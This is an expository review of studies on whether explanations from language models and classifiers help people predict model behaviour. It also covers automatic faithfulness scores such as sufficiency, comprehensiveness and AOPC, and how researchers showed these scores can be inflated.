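The yes/no questions came from StrategyQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Three Mechanical Turk workers who had passed an 11-question exam judged each follow-up. When the models reasoned before answering, precision was 77.3% for GPT-3.5 and 81.1% for GPT-4. When they explained afterwards, it was 76.8% and 83.9%, so writing the reasoning first made no clear difference. To check the test, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a very bad explanation.

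In a second task, the models picked the more helpful of two replies to an online post. GPT-4, rather than people, predicted the models' picks because people agreed with each other too little. Precision was between 85% and 93%.

The average precision of 79.8% is less impressive than it looks, because every annotator saw the explanations and there is no baseline for comparison. The models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the follow-ups were about as hard, someone who ignored the explanations but knew all the right answers would have matched the models about 76% of the time. Precision also excludes the roughly 41% of follow-ups for which people couldn't infer an answer, which makes narrow explanations look better than they are.

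The researchers also had people rate how plausible each explanation was. Each question had four explanations, because two models each explained once before answering and once after. Among these, the correlation between plausibility and precision was almost zero (0.01 to 0.02). Different people's ratings correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings were noisy but not meaningless. The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models' behavior easier to predict.

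They argue that noise can't account for the missing link, but their precision scores are noisier than this suggests. An explanation had only about six usable follow-ups, so a precision of 80% has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 6) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points. Noise of this size would weaken any correlation, though it probably wouldn't reduce a strong one to almost nothing. The explanation about Casablanca shows how the two can come apart, since it is coherent and broadly true but leads readers to the wrong prediction about pork belly.

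### Peas, hummingbirds and dollar bills

The model that wrote the follow-up questions had worked examples to imitate. In one, the first question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The answer is no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the expected answer is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

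Mayne and colleagues object that this mainly tests world knowledge. To predict the answer, a person has to know what weight the model uses for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. If the model uses 3 grams, it will answer "no". That answer is consistent with its explanation but lowers the precision score. Conversely, someone who already believes that peas and dollar bills both weigh about a gram can predict "yes" without reading the explanation.

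The test was designed with part of this problem in mind. People were told to follow the model's explanation wherever it applied and to use their own knowledge for anything it left out, because finding out what the model believes for every follow-up would take too long. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means that precision partly measures how much general knowledge the model and its readers share.

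Follow-up questions can also stay too close to the original or make no sense. Mayne and colleagues criticize tests that change only one thing at a time, because these can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors interact. They also criticize random word insertions and unrestricted edits by language models, which can produce irrelevant questions. When they applied one earlier method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records. They instead pair real records that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, so an observer has all the facts about both patients.

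### Seven ways to change a question

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares several kinds of follow-up. Unlike the 2023 study, it has people make predictions both with and without the explanation. The participants were 28 student volunteers. Most used language models regularly, but only two knew explanation methods in depth.

Participants worked with 50 StrategyQA questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained. In the first phase, they saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated how confident they were that they could predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, made a required yes-or-no guess, and wrote a short justification. In the second phase, they did the same with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer in view.

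Each original question had seven follow-ups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote one each. The other four came from specific kinds of edit:

- A *presupposition flip* changes a condition so that the answer should reverse. For instance, one question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up supposed that the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of pins.
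- *Contextualization* adds one or two relevant facts to the question.
- *Lexical substitution* replaces the key term with a synonym or a broader term.
- *Scalar adjustment* makes a word such as "all" weaker or stronger, for example by changing it to "some".

| Follow-up | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Model's answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
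| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | 53% |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | 35% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | 40% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | 40% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | |

*People's accuracy at predicting GPT-4, from* Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? *The last column gives how often the answer to the follow-up differed from the original answer in the full dataset. With 50 predictions per cell, 47% is impossible, and 46% would fit the overall score.*

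The paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent for both people and language models, but the table doesn't support this for people. Their accuracy rose for all four kinds of edited question, but only by one to three answers out of 50. For the questions written by language models, it fell by one answer in one case and otherwise stayed about the same. The paper's results section more accurately calls the improvement "modest and uneven".

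Overall, people got 222 of 350 predictions right with explanations and 215 without. If the two phases were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 350 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 350) ≈ 0.037

so the gain is 2 points with a margin of error of about 7. It could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a gain of 9 points or a loss of 5.

Both phases used the same questions, so a more sensitive test would be a paired comparison of how many predictions went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. A net gain of seven would be statistically significant only if no more than nine of the 350 predictions had changed in either direction. Probably more than nine changed, since participants described switching both ways in their written comments.

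Users' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, far more than their accuracy did. Some of the increase in confidence may come from seeing the questions a second time. Even so, a user who feels much surer after reading an explanation but is barely more accurate may rely on the model when they shouldn't.

How accurately participants predicted GPT-4's answers depended far more on the kind of follow-up question than on the explanation. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% across the kinds of follow-up, and it was highest where GPT-4's answer changed least often. Many participants wrote that they had expected the same answer again. This works well when a follow-up is almost a paraphrase and badly when it is meant to reverse the answer. The choice of follow-ups alone could therefore make people look good or bad at predicting GPT-4.

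The low scores on questions written by language models are puzzling, because *Do Models Explain Themselves?* used similar questions from the same dataset and found a precision of about 80%. Having to guess every time explains part of the difference. If people are right about 80% of the 59% of follow-ups that an explanation settles, and about half of the rest, they will score

0.59 × 0.80 + 0.41 × 0.50 ≈ 0.68

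But the volunteers got only about 53% (±8 points) of these questions right with explanations. Another likely reason is that the two studies gave the question-writing models different information. In the 2023 study, the model saw the explanation and wrote follow-ups to suit it. In the 2026 study, the prompt contained only the original question and its yes or no answer, so an explanation would be relevant to the follow-up only by chance. Follow-ups written to suit an explanation measure how well it works where it applies, but not how often users will face such questions.

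### When a reason carries over

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a criterion that also applies to the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4's explanation mentioned programs that provide free or cheap lunches to *eligible* students. The volunteer inferred that few students are guaranteed a lunch at school, and used this to predict the next answer. In the first phase, people in such cases often just assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again.

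An explanation helps less when the follow-up question changes a condition the explanation doesn't address. In one explanation, GPT-4 wrote that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When the follow-up changed the conditions, a participant wrote that they weren't sure whether the model would still give the same answer.

The bowling question shows why even a detailed explanation can fail to tell people how a model will answer a related question. GPT-4 gave several reasons why Oscars can't replace bowling pins, including their shape, weight, purpose as awards and the damage they would suffer. The follow-up removes the objections about shape and weight. Someone who thinks these were decisive will predict "yes", while someone who thinks an award is still the wrong thing to bowl at will predict "no". The explanation lists the reasons but doesn't indicate which would have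 been enough on its own. Hase and Bansal found the same problem with LIME and Anchor.

Explanations can also lead people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. In one such case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would judge police officers to be in danger. The paper calls such details persuasive but not diagnostic, because they sound relevant but don't determine the model's next answer. Along with the jump in confidence, this suggests that readers have trouble telling which parts of an explanation they can rely on.

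### Why the model judges gained more

Two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, also did the prediction task. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.15 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.02 for people. The paper attributes GPT-4.1's smaller gain to its higher accuracy without explanations, which left less room for improvement.

However, these gains aren't comparable with the human result, because the judges could decline to guess and the researchers counted every refusal as a wrong answer. When GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions and its chains of thought served as the explanations, seeing the explanation increased the share of questions the weaker judge answered from 57% to 91%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. Most of its reported 33-point gain therefore came from answering more often.

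People had to guess even when they had no idea. If the weaker judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its expected accuracy would have been

without explanations: 0.476 + 0.434 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

with explanations: 0.807 + 0.086 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85

This is a gain of 16 points instead of 33. The same adjustment cuts the stronger judge's gain from 15 points to 7. The judges still appear to benefit more than people did, but the gap is much smaller than in the unadjusted figures.

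The judges and the people also made different predictions. The weaker judge agreed with people on 60% of the items without explanations and 59% with them. For GPT-4.1, agreement averaged 57% over the seven kinds of follow-up, with or without explanations. Random yes-or-no answers would agree on 50%. On presupposition flips, the weaker judge agreed with people on only 35% of the items without explanations and 30% with them.

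The follow-up questions that best test an explanation also differed between the two judges and people. The weaker judge usually gained most on lexical substitutions, while scalar adjustments were among the types where the stronger judge gained most. People gained most on contextualized questions, where GPT-4.1 gained only one or two points from GPT-4's explanations because it already did well without them.

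### Predicting a summary or medical advice

A yes/no answer is easy to compare with a prediction, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a paragraph. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, instead test whether the model's output contains what its explanation promised. They had GPT-4 Turbo summarize news stories and answer medical questions, explaining itself each time, and then split each explanation e into separate points a. For a new input x′ with output M(x′),

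precision = (number of points a in e that appear in M(x′)) / (number of points in e)

For news, the model might explain that a summary should include the key event and a quotation. A new story counts only if it contains both, and precision is the share of these points that appear in the model's summary of that story. For medical questions, a new question counts only if it mentions all the patient details in the explanation, and precision is the share of the explanation's suggestions that the model repeats in its answer to the new question.

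| Task | When the model explained | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

*Results from six student annotators, from Limpijankit and colleagues.*

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on skill-based tasks, such as summarizing, than on knowledge-based ones. But their prompts asked for different kinds of explanation. For news summaries, the model had to describe its approach in general terms without revealing the story's topic. For medical questions, it had to name specific symptoms, causes and recommendations. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so a reader could predict that without an explanation. The study had no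 condition without explanations, so the high precision for news may mainly reflect how easily a summary can match a vague description.

The medical scores may be too low for a different reason. Limpijankit and colleagues point out that someone who has chest pain during exercise may get very different advice if they add that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement. The new question can pass the test for a valid follow-up because it still mentions the chest pain. But a sensible reader wouldn't expect the same advice, and a model that changes its advice isn't contradicting its explanation. GPT-4 Turbo also split only 57% of the medical explanations into points correctly, compared with 96% for news.

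The researchers checked that the scoring works in principle by giving the model its original explanation and having it write the new output to follow it. Precision was 1.00. This shows that annotators can recognize advice that follows the explanation, but not that a reader should have expected that advice for the changed question.

The annotators checked lists of points against finished texts. The prediction was a rule that the researchers had built into the scoring, and the annotators made none themselves. The study therefore measures whether outputs follow their explanations, which they must do for users to predict them successfully, but not whether users can actually predict them.

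### Showing how the model answers smaller questions

One can ask a model the smaller questions that make up the original one, instead of asking it for its reasons. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, did this with questions that require combining facts from different passages. One question was about the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded the company Ignite! Learning. Its smaller questions were who the businessman was (Neil Bush) and who his mother was (Barbara Bush). A separate program wrote the smaller questions, and the system under test answered them.

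Fifty people predicted whether the system had answered the main question correctly. The researchers balanced the set so that the system was right on 50 of the 100 questions. They also rotated the conditions across groups, so that each group saw a given question in only one condition. The gain therefore couldn't have come from practice with the same question.

| What people saw along with the main question | Accuracy |
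|---|---|
| The system's answer | 58.2% |
| The answer and the smaller questions | 56.6% |
| The answer, the smaller questions and the system's answers to them | 63.5% |
| The smaller questions and the system's answers to them | 53.1% |
| The source passages, the smaller questions and the system's answers to them | 57.0% |

*Accuracy at predicting whether the system was right, from Xie and colleagues.*

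Seeing the system's answers to the smaller questions raised people's accuracy by about 5 points, a statistically significant difference. Seeing the smaller questions alone didn't help. One reason the answers helped is that the system got 85% of the smaller questions right when its main answer was correct, but only 64% when its main answer was wrong. Readers can also notice when the answer to the last smaller question contradicts the main answer.

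The gain came from people recognizing more of the wrong answers. They recognized about 83% of the correct answers without this help and 82% with it. Since half the answers were correct, the accuracy figures imply that people recognized about 33% of the wrong answers without the help and 45% with it. Highlights had the opposite effect in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues got these results with carefully prepared smaller questions. When three existing programs wrote the smaller questions instead, 30 other participants scored 53% to 58%, no better than people who had seen just the main answer. The comparison is rough because these participants saw only 60 of the 100 questions, but it suggests that the benefit depends on good smaller questions, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

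### Learning the answer or learning the model

Many studies of written explanations measure only whether people can answer the question themselves, which overlaps with judging whether a system is right. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people answered a question, read a model's explanation and answered again. An explanation counted as "useful" if it changed a wrong answer to a right one, "not useful" if the final answer was wrong, and "unsure" if the person was right both times. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer was used.

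On StrategyQA, 18% of the explanations were useful, 35% were not useful and 47% were classed as unsure. On a set of science questions, 15% were useful and 55% were not. A more accurate model didn't necessarily write more useful explanations. T5-large answered 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60%, but 15% of T5-large's explanations were useful, compared with 20% of GPT-3's.

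Joshi and colleagues also used follow-up questions. After reading that the Moscow Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85, for example, people might have to say whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Useful explanations improved people's answers, while those that were not useful often made them worse. The design resembles counterfactual simulation, but Joshi and colleagues compared people's answers with the correct ones rather than the model's. The result therefore shows that an explanation can teach people facts they can apply to other questions, but not that it helps them predict the model's answers.

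When a model is mistaken, an explanation that helps people predict its answers can also misinform them about the subject. One explanation that counted as useful put the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but still led people to the right answer about whether Al Capone could have read works from that period. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model explains that an elephant couldn't easily defeat a macaque because an elephant weighs about one pound. This misinforms readers about elephants, but a reader who takes it at face value will predict that the model will also say an elephant would lose to a tiger. A simulation test should reward this kind of prediction.

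## Do automatic faithfulness scores agree with tests on people?

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers more often judge rationales by automatic scores. To compute these scores, they delete words from a text, rerun the model and measure how much its output changes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* argues that such scores assess only internal properties of an explanation, such as how well it reflects the model's decision process, and not whether it is useful to the person receiving it. A few studies have computed automatic scores and tested people on the same explanations, so the two can be compared.

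### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the perturbation curve

The standard scores come from ERASER, a collection of datasets and measures that DeYoung and colleagues released for models with rationales. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class on the full text x. Let m(r) be the probability of the same class when the model receives only the rationale r, and m(x∖r) the probability when it receives everything except the rationale. Then

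sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.85 on the highlighted words (the rationale) alone and 0.40 on the rest. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the probability barely drops when the other words are removed, and high comprehensiveness, because it drops a lot when the rationale is removed. Some later papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better.

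Many explanation methods give every word an importance score and leave open how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of human rationales for the dataset or avoid a single cutoff. In the second case, they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops in probability. This average is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC:

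AOPC = (1/6) Σₖ [m(x) − m(x∖rₖ)], for k = 0 to 5

where r₀ is empty and r₁ to r₅ are the five growing sets of words. If the five drops are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, the AOPC is 1.32 / 6 = 0.22. Sufficiency has an equivalent average.

On film reviews, three methods ranked in the opposite order on comprehensiveness from their order on agreement with human rationales. Attention weights agreed best with the words people had marked (0.417 on a scale up to 1, where random scores got 0.259), followed by gradients (0.385) and LIME (0.280). On comprehensiveness, where higher is better, LIME scored 0.187, gradients 0.142 and attention 0.129. A developer who wanted plausible highlights would therefore pick the method that did worst on comprehensiveness. On sufficiency, where lower is better, attention (0.097) came between LIME (0.093) and gradients (0.112).

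### When the model picks its own rationale

DeYoung and colleagues don't compute these scores for selector-predictor models, which they call "inherently faithful" because it is clear which words the predictor used. For these models, they report only how well the rationales agree with human ones. This doesn't test the selector's part in the decision, but the scores wouldn't help much with that either.

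The design of a rationale model almost guarantees a good sufficiency score. If researchers give the rationale straight to the predictor, it receives the same words as before, so its output is the same and the sufficiency score is a perfect 0, however the selector chose the words. In the counterexample by Zheng and colleagues, "Interesting movie" would get a perfect score as an explanation of a negative label.

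Researchers could instead run the whole model on the rationale, so that the selector chooses again from the two words "Interesting movie". The hidden classifier might well label them positive, and then the sufficiency score would be very poor. The same rationale can therefore get the best possible score or a very poor one, depending on whether researchers run the whole model or only part of it.

Comprehensiveness has a similar ambiguity. Suppose researchers delete "disappointed" from the review about Iran and give the other twelve words to the predictor. The predictor was trained only on short selections, so it has never seen a nearly complete review. Its confidence could fall because the word is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. If researchers instead run the whole model on the twelve words, the selector can pick a substitute such as "short", and the predictor may output "negative"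 as confidently as before. Comprehensiveness would then be close to zero, even though the original output was based only on "disappointed".

Training also pushes some of these models towards good scores. The prediction loss of Lei and colleagues rewards sufficient rationales, and the complement predictor of Yu, Chang and colleagues rewards comprehensive ones. DeYoung and colleagues took the idea for their two scores from the paper that introduced the complement predictor. A good score for such a model may show only that the training worked. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes the general risk that a score tracks explanation quality among existing systems but stops doing so once developers build new systems to raise the score.

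### Human rationales can score badly

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) checked the scores by applying them to rationales that people had marked, using six datasets and four kinds of model, all trained on full texts. Human rationales often scored poorly. On five of the six datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for much simpler models. With RoBERTa, their average comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5.

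Some human rationales scored poorly because the annotator left out relevant text. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, the model had to check a claim about when the album *No Way Out* was released. The annotator's rationale omitted the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is best. Another annotator marked one insult in a comment but missed a second. That rationale had a perfect sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the model could still recognize an attack from the other insult.

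In other cases, the rationale was fine but the score was misleading. One text describes a man who "sits" on a couch, and the statement to check describes him as "laying" on it. The annotator marked those two words, which are all a person needs to spot the contradiction. But the model hadn't learned that they conflict, so sufficiency was 0.002. In a friendly comment that ended "have a good one", the annotator had no attack to mark, so the rationale was empty. Its sufficiency was still 0.971, because the model outputs "no attack" even when it receives no text.

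Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each result with the model's output on an empty text, m(∅):

normalized sufficiency = [m(r) − m(∅)] / [m(x) − m(∅)]

normalized comprehensiveness = [m(x) − m(x∖r)] / [m(x) − m(∅)]

Both scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the worked example, suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.30 on an empty text. Normalized sufficiency is then 0.55 / 0.60 ≈ 0.92. If the model instead gives "negative" 0.80 on an empty text, normalized sufficiency drops to 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, even though the raw figures are the same.

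Normalization doesn't change the fact that a model trained on full texts is being tested on fragments. Carton and colleagues therefore also trained RoBERTa on rationales alone, and its accuracy on rationales rose for four of the six datasets. So part of the apparent insufficiency came from unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence.

Even a real loss of confidence may not matter in practice. Human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85 on reading-comprehension questions and almost the same on sentences from film reviews, but when RoBERTa was given only the rationale, its accuracy rose on the questions and fell on the film reviews. The scores also kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, so the same rationale can get different scores from two versions of a model that classify equally well.

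### Better scores with the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, used these unfamiliar fragments to deliberately raise the scores. They trained a detector to tell whether an input is an ordinary text, a rationale or a text with its rationale removed, and which label the rationale belongs to. Ordinary texts go to the original model, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. The system gives the matching label a probability of 1 if the input is a rationale and 0 if it is a text with its rationale removed.

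In their example, a model is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident once the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the detector in place, confidence without the rationale drops to zero and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, but a user who enters the review sees no difference.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better for both scores. The two then add up to

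[m(r) − m(x)] + [m(x) − m(x∖r)] = m(r) − m(x∖r)

which can't exceed 1. The model's output on the full text cancels out, so the total depends entirely on inputs that ordinary users never enter.

For attention-based explanations of film reviews, the trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 and the total from 0.07 to 0.80. For randomly highlighted words, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65, above LIME's 0.38 without the trick. The model's F1 score on ordinary reviews stayed at 92.4. An honest developer wouldn't build such a system, but these results show that a poor explanation can get a high score.

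Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a score that other researchers designed to detect rationales that merely encode the label. It uses a separate network, trained on texts with random words hidden, to predict the correct label from the rationale. If a selector picks a full stop to signal "positive", this network shouldn't be able to decode the signal, so its accuracy should be low.

To get around this, Hsia and colleagues took the model's label and highlighted the words most typical of that label in the training data. This closely resembles the version of Zheng and colleagues' counterexample that picks sentiment words after a hidden classifier has decided. With ten highlighted words, the separate network was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the model. Hsia and colleagues treated only a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so these highlights passed. One-word highlights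 failed because accuracy fell to 61.5%.

Like the highlights in that counterexample, these can't explain how the model reached its answer. Yet a person who saw ten typically positive words would correctly guess "positive". A prediction test that shows people the highlights would therefore fail in the same way as EVAL-X.

### 15,300 guesses about two classifiers

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, compared deletion scores directly with people's predictions of a model's output. The models were two small neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative with 83% accuracy, and the other sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Neither was a selector-predictor model, so the explanations came from separate methods:

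- **Word omission** deletes one word at a time and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls.
- **Saliency** uses the gradient of the output with respect to each word.
- **LIME** fits its weighted sum to altered copies of the text. Nguyen tried it with 500 to 5,000 copies.
- **Random** selection served as a baseline.

Nguyen computed two automatic scores, the AOPC and the *switching point*. Nguyen calculated the AOPC by deleting the ten most important words one after another. The switching point is the share of a text's words that must be deleted, most important first, before the prediction changes. A better explanation has a higher AOPC and a lower switching point.

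Crowd workers saw the full text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output, knowing that the classifier could be wrong. It had mislabeled 62 of the 162 reviews and 44 of the 144 posts. Five workers judged each explanation, making 8,100 guesses about reviews and 7,200 about posts.

| Method | Reviews: AOPC | Reviews: switching point | Reviews: people correct | Posts: AOPC | Posts: switching point | Posts: people correct |
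|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 | 68.4% | 52.2% | 0.011 | 88.8% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 0.213 | 19.7% | 79.8% | 0.128 | 53.3% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.243 | 6.6% | 85.1% | 0.139 | 25.9% | 76.1% |
| Word omission | 0.244 | 6.4% | 86.8% | 0.142 | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| Saliency | 0.244 | 6.4% | 85.1% | 0.142 | 22.3% | 79.0% |

*Automatic scores and people's accuracy at predicting the classifier, from Nguyen.*

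People predicted the classifier's output far better with real explanations than with random highlights, but they seem to have relied on the highlighted words and hardly read the reviews. The breakdown of right and wrong answers suggests that, with random highlights, their guesses matched a review's *true* sentiment only about 56% of the time. Anyone who read a whole film review would normally do much better. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how clearly the highlighted words pointed to a label. Label leakage probably helped too, because the highlights were on the same texts whose labels people had to predict.

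### Agreement across methods and across single explanations

When each of the five methods counts as one data point, the correlation between AOPC and people's accuracy is above 0.99 for reviews and about 0.97 for posts. Much of this agreement comes from the random baseline, which is far below the other methods on both measures. Among the four real methods, the agreement is weaker for posts, where word omission had the highest AOPC but came third in people's accuracy.

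Nguyen also made good explanations gradually worse by replacing some of the ten saliency words in each review with random ones. As the number of replaced words rose from zero to eight, the AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04 and people's accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. The AOPC can thus detect large differences in quality that also affect people's accuracy.

Agreement was much weaker when each explanation counted as one data point. Nguyen calculated the correlation between an explanation's AOPC and the share of its five workers who guessed correctly, separately for each type of right and wrong prediction. For reviews, it was about 0.15 where the classifier was right and 0.29 to 0.37 where it was wrong. For posts, it ranged from 0.34 down to −0.16, so in one group better scores tended to go with slightly worse guesses. These figures pool all the methods, including random highlights, and the correlation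 within a single method could be weaker still.

Random variation in people's answers explains part of the gap. With five guesses per explanation, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 18 points. For reviews, each method's average is based on 1,620 guesses, which reduces the standard error to about 1 point. The automatic score can therefore agree almost perfectly with people's average accuracy across methods, even when it poorly predicts their accuracy on any one explanation.

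The two measures also move in opposite directions as the classifier's confidence rises. Explanations of more confident predictions had much lower AOPCs, with a correlation of about −0.87 for the better methods on reviews, but people guessed those predictions more accurately. A plausible reason is that a glowing review contains so much praise that plenty remains after ten words are deleted, and so much praise also makes the label easy for people to guess.

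Nguyen therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the classifier's confidence and for whether its prediction was right. For reviews, people's accuracy was about 5 points higher when the AOPC was 0.1 higher. But these factors together explained only 13% of the variation in people's accuracy. On this evidence, a developer could use the AOPC to reject a method that is little better than random, but it wouldn't help a user decide which highlights to rely on.

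### A faithful rationale that misleads and a random one that doesn't

One of Nguyen's examples shows how an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The classifier labeled a negative film review positive, and word omission identified ten important words, including "unhappy", "quentin", "fiction" and "clint". The classifier had learned from the reviews in its training data to treat the names as positive. The highlight reflected this accurately, but most workers, who couldn't know what the classifier had learned about the names, guessed "negative".

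A post from the atheism newsgroup led to the same problem. The highlighted words included "thank", "discussions", "seminary" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. The classifier predicted Christianity with high confidence, and deleting a small share of the words was enough to flip the prediction, so the explanation had a good switching point. The workers could tell from the text that the post came from an atheist newsgroup, and wrongly guessed that the classifier had predicted atheism.

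The opposite happened with posts that the classifier got right. For one of the two classes, people who saw ten random words highlighted predicted the classifier's answer correctly 66.4% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the ten words chosen by word omission. With 250 guesses each, that difference is well within chance. Random words have an AOPC of almost zero, but readers can often tell what a post is about without any highlights, and on these posts the classifier's answer is the same as theirs. When the classifier wrongly rejected that class, readers' own knowledge didn't help, and they were right 51.4% of the time with random words and 75.4% with word omission.

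A deletion score depends only on how the model's output changes when words are removed. A person making a prediction also needs to know which class each word supports, and a highlight on "quentin" doesn't show that. Nguyen suggests also showing how often the important words occur in each class, which would be similar to the word lists that helped people in the study by Arora and colleagues.

### Heat maps for images

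The close agreement across methods doesn't hold for image models. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 people predict the outputs of image classifiers. Participants first studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps of the important pixels, then predicted its output on new images without heat maps. Separate groups did the task with and without explanations, so practice couldn't account for the difference between them.

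The heat maps helped a great deal on a task where the model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the last of three sessions, people who had studied heat maps from a method called GradCAM were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. But on a set of everyday images, half of which the model had misclassified, GradCAM users scored 54.1%, lower than the 58.8% for people without explanations.

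None of the faithfulness scores that Colin and colleagues tried predicted which methods would help people. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that on two of the three datasets, methods with higher faithfulness scores were less useful to people. Colin and colleagues tested only six methods on each dataset, so these correlations are imprecise. They also tested only serious methods, whereas most of the agreement in Nguyen's study came from the gap between random words and everything else. A score that detects this gap may still fail to separate one decent method from another.

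In two other image studies, people did a task instead of predicting the model's output. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople and 11 experts whether a classifier's label for an image was correct. The laypeople were right 72.6% of the time with GradCAM heat maps and 72.4% with just the classifier's confidence. Their accuracy had little connection with three automatic scores, but those scores measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, because they were based on how well a heat map overlapped with a box that people had drawn around the object.

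In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), 62 people labeled faces as happy or angry. They first saw only the 5% of pixels that an explanation method ranked as most important, and this share rose in steps to 60%. The researchers also measured the model's accuracy on the same masked images, which is similar to a sufficiency test.

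Of the three methods, people clearly did best with guided backpropagation, a filtered version of the gradient, and worst with the plain gradient. The methods had no clear ranking by the model's accuracy, and in some conditions the plain gradient came first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people don't reflect what makes an explanation useful to humans.

Their model was too weak to support such a broad conclusion. On full images, it recognized 47% of the angry faces and 67% of the happy ones, or about 59% overall. Always answering "happy" would have been right for 69 of the 114 faces, or 61%. If a model can barely tell the two expressions apart on full images, its accuracy on masked images is weak evidence of which pixels matter. People, meanwhile, would do well with any method that preserved the outline of a smile, whether or not the model used that outline. When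 the model was wrong, people tended to give the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods.

### Three human tasks, three rankings

Even two tests on people can disagree about which explanations are best. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested nine methods on three tasks:

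1. People compared highlights from two models that had given a text the same label, and picked the more reasonable model. One of the models was in fact less accurate.
2. People saw only the top three pieces of evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the class. They scored points for matching the model, even when it was wrong.
3. People saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with the model's probabilities, and guessed the *true* class.

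The second task is the only one in which people predict the model's output, and it resembles reading the label off a rationale. Each answer scored between −1 (confident and wrong) and 1 (confident and right). The texts were Amazon product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers, and half of the predictions were wrong for each type of text.

| Method | Pick the better model | Guess the model's class | Guess the true class |
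|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
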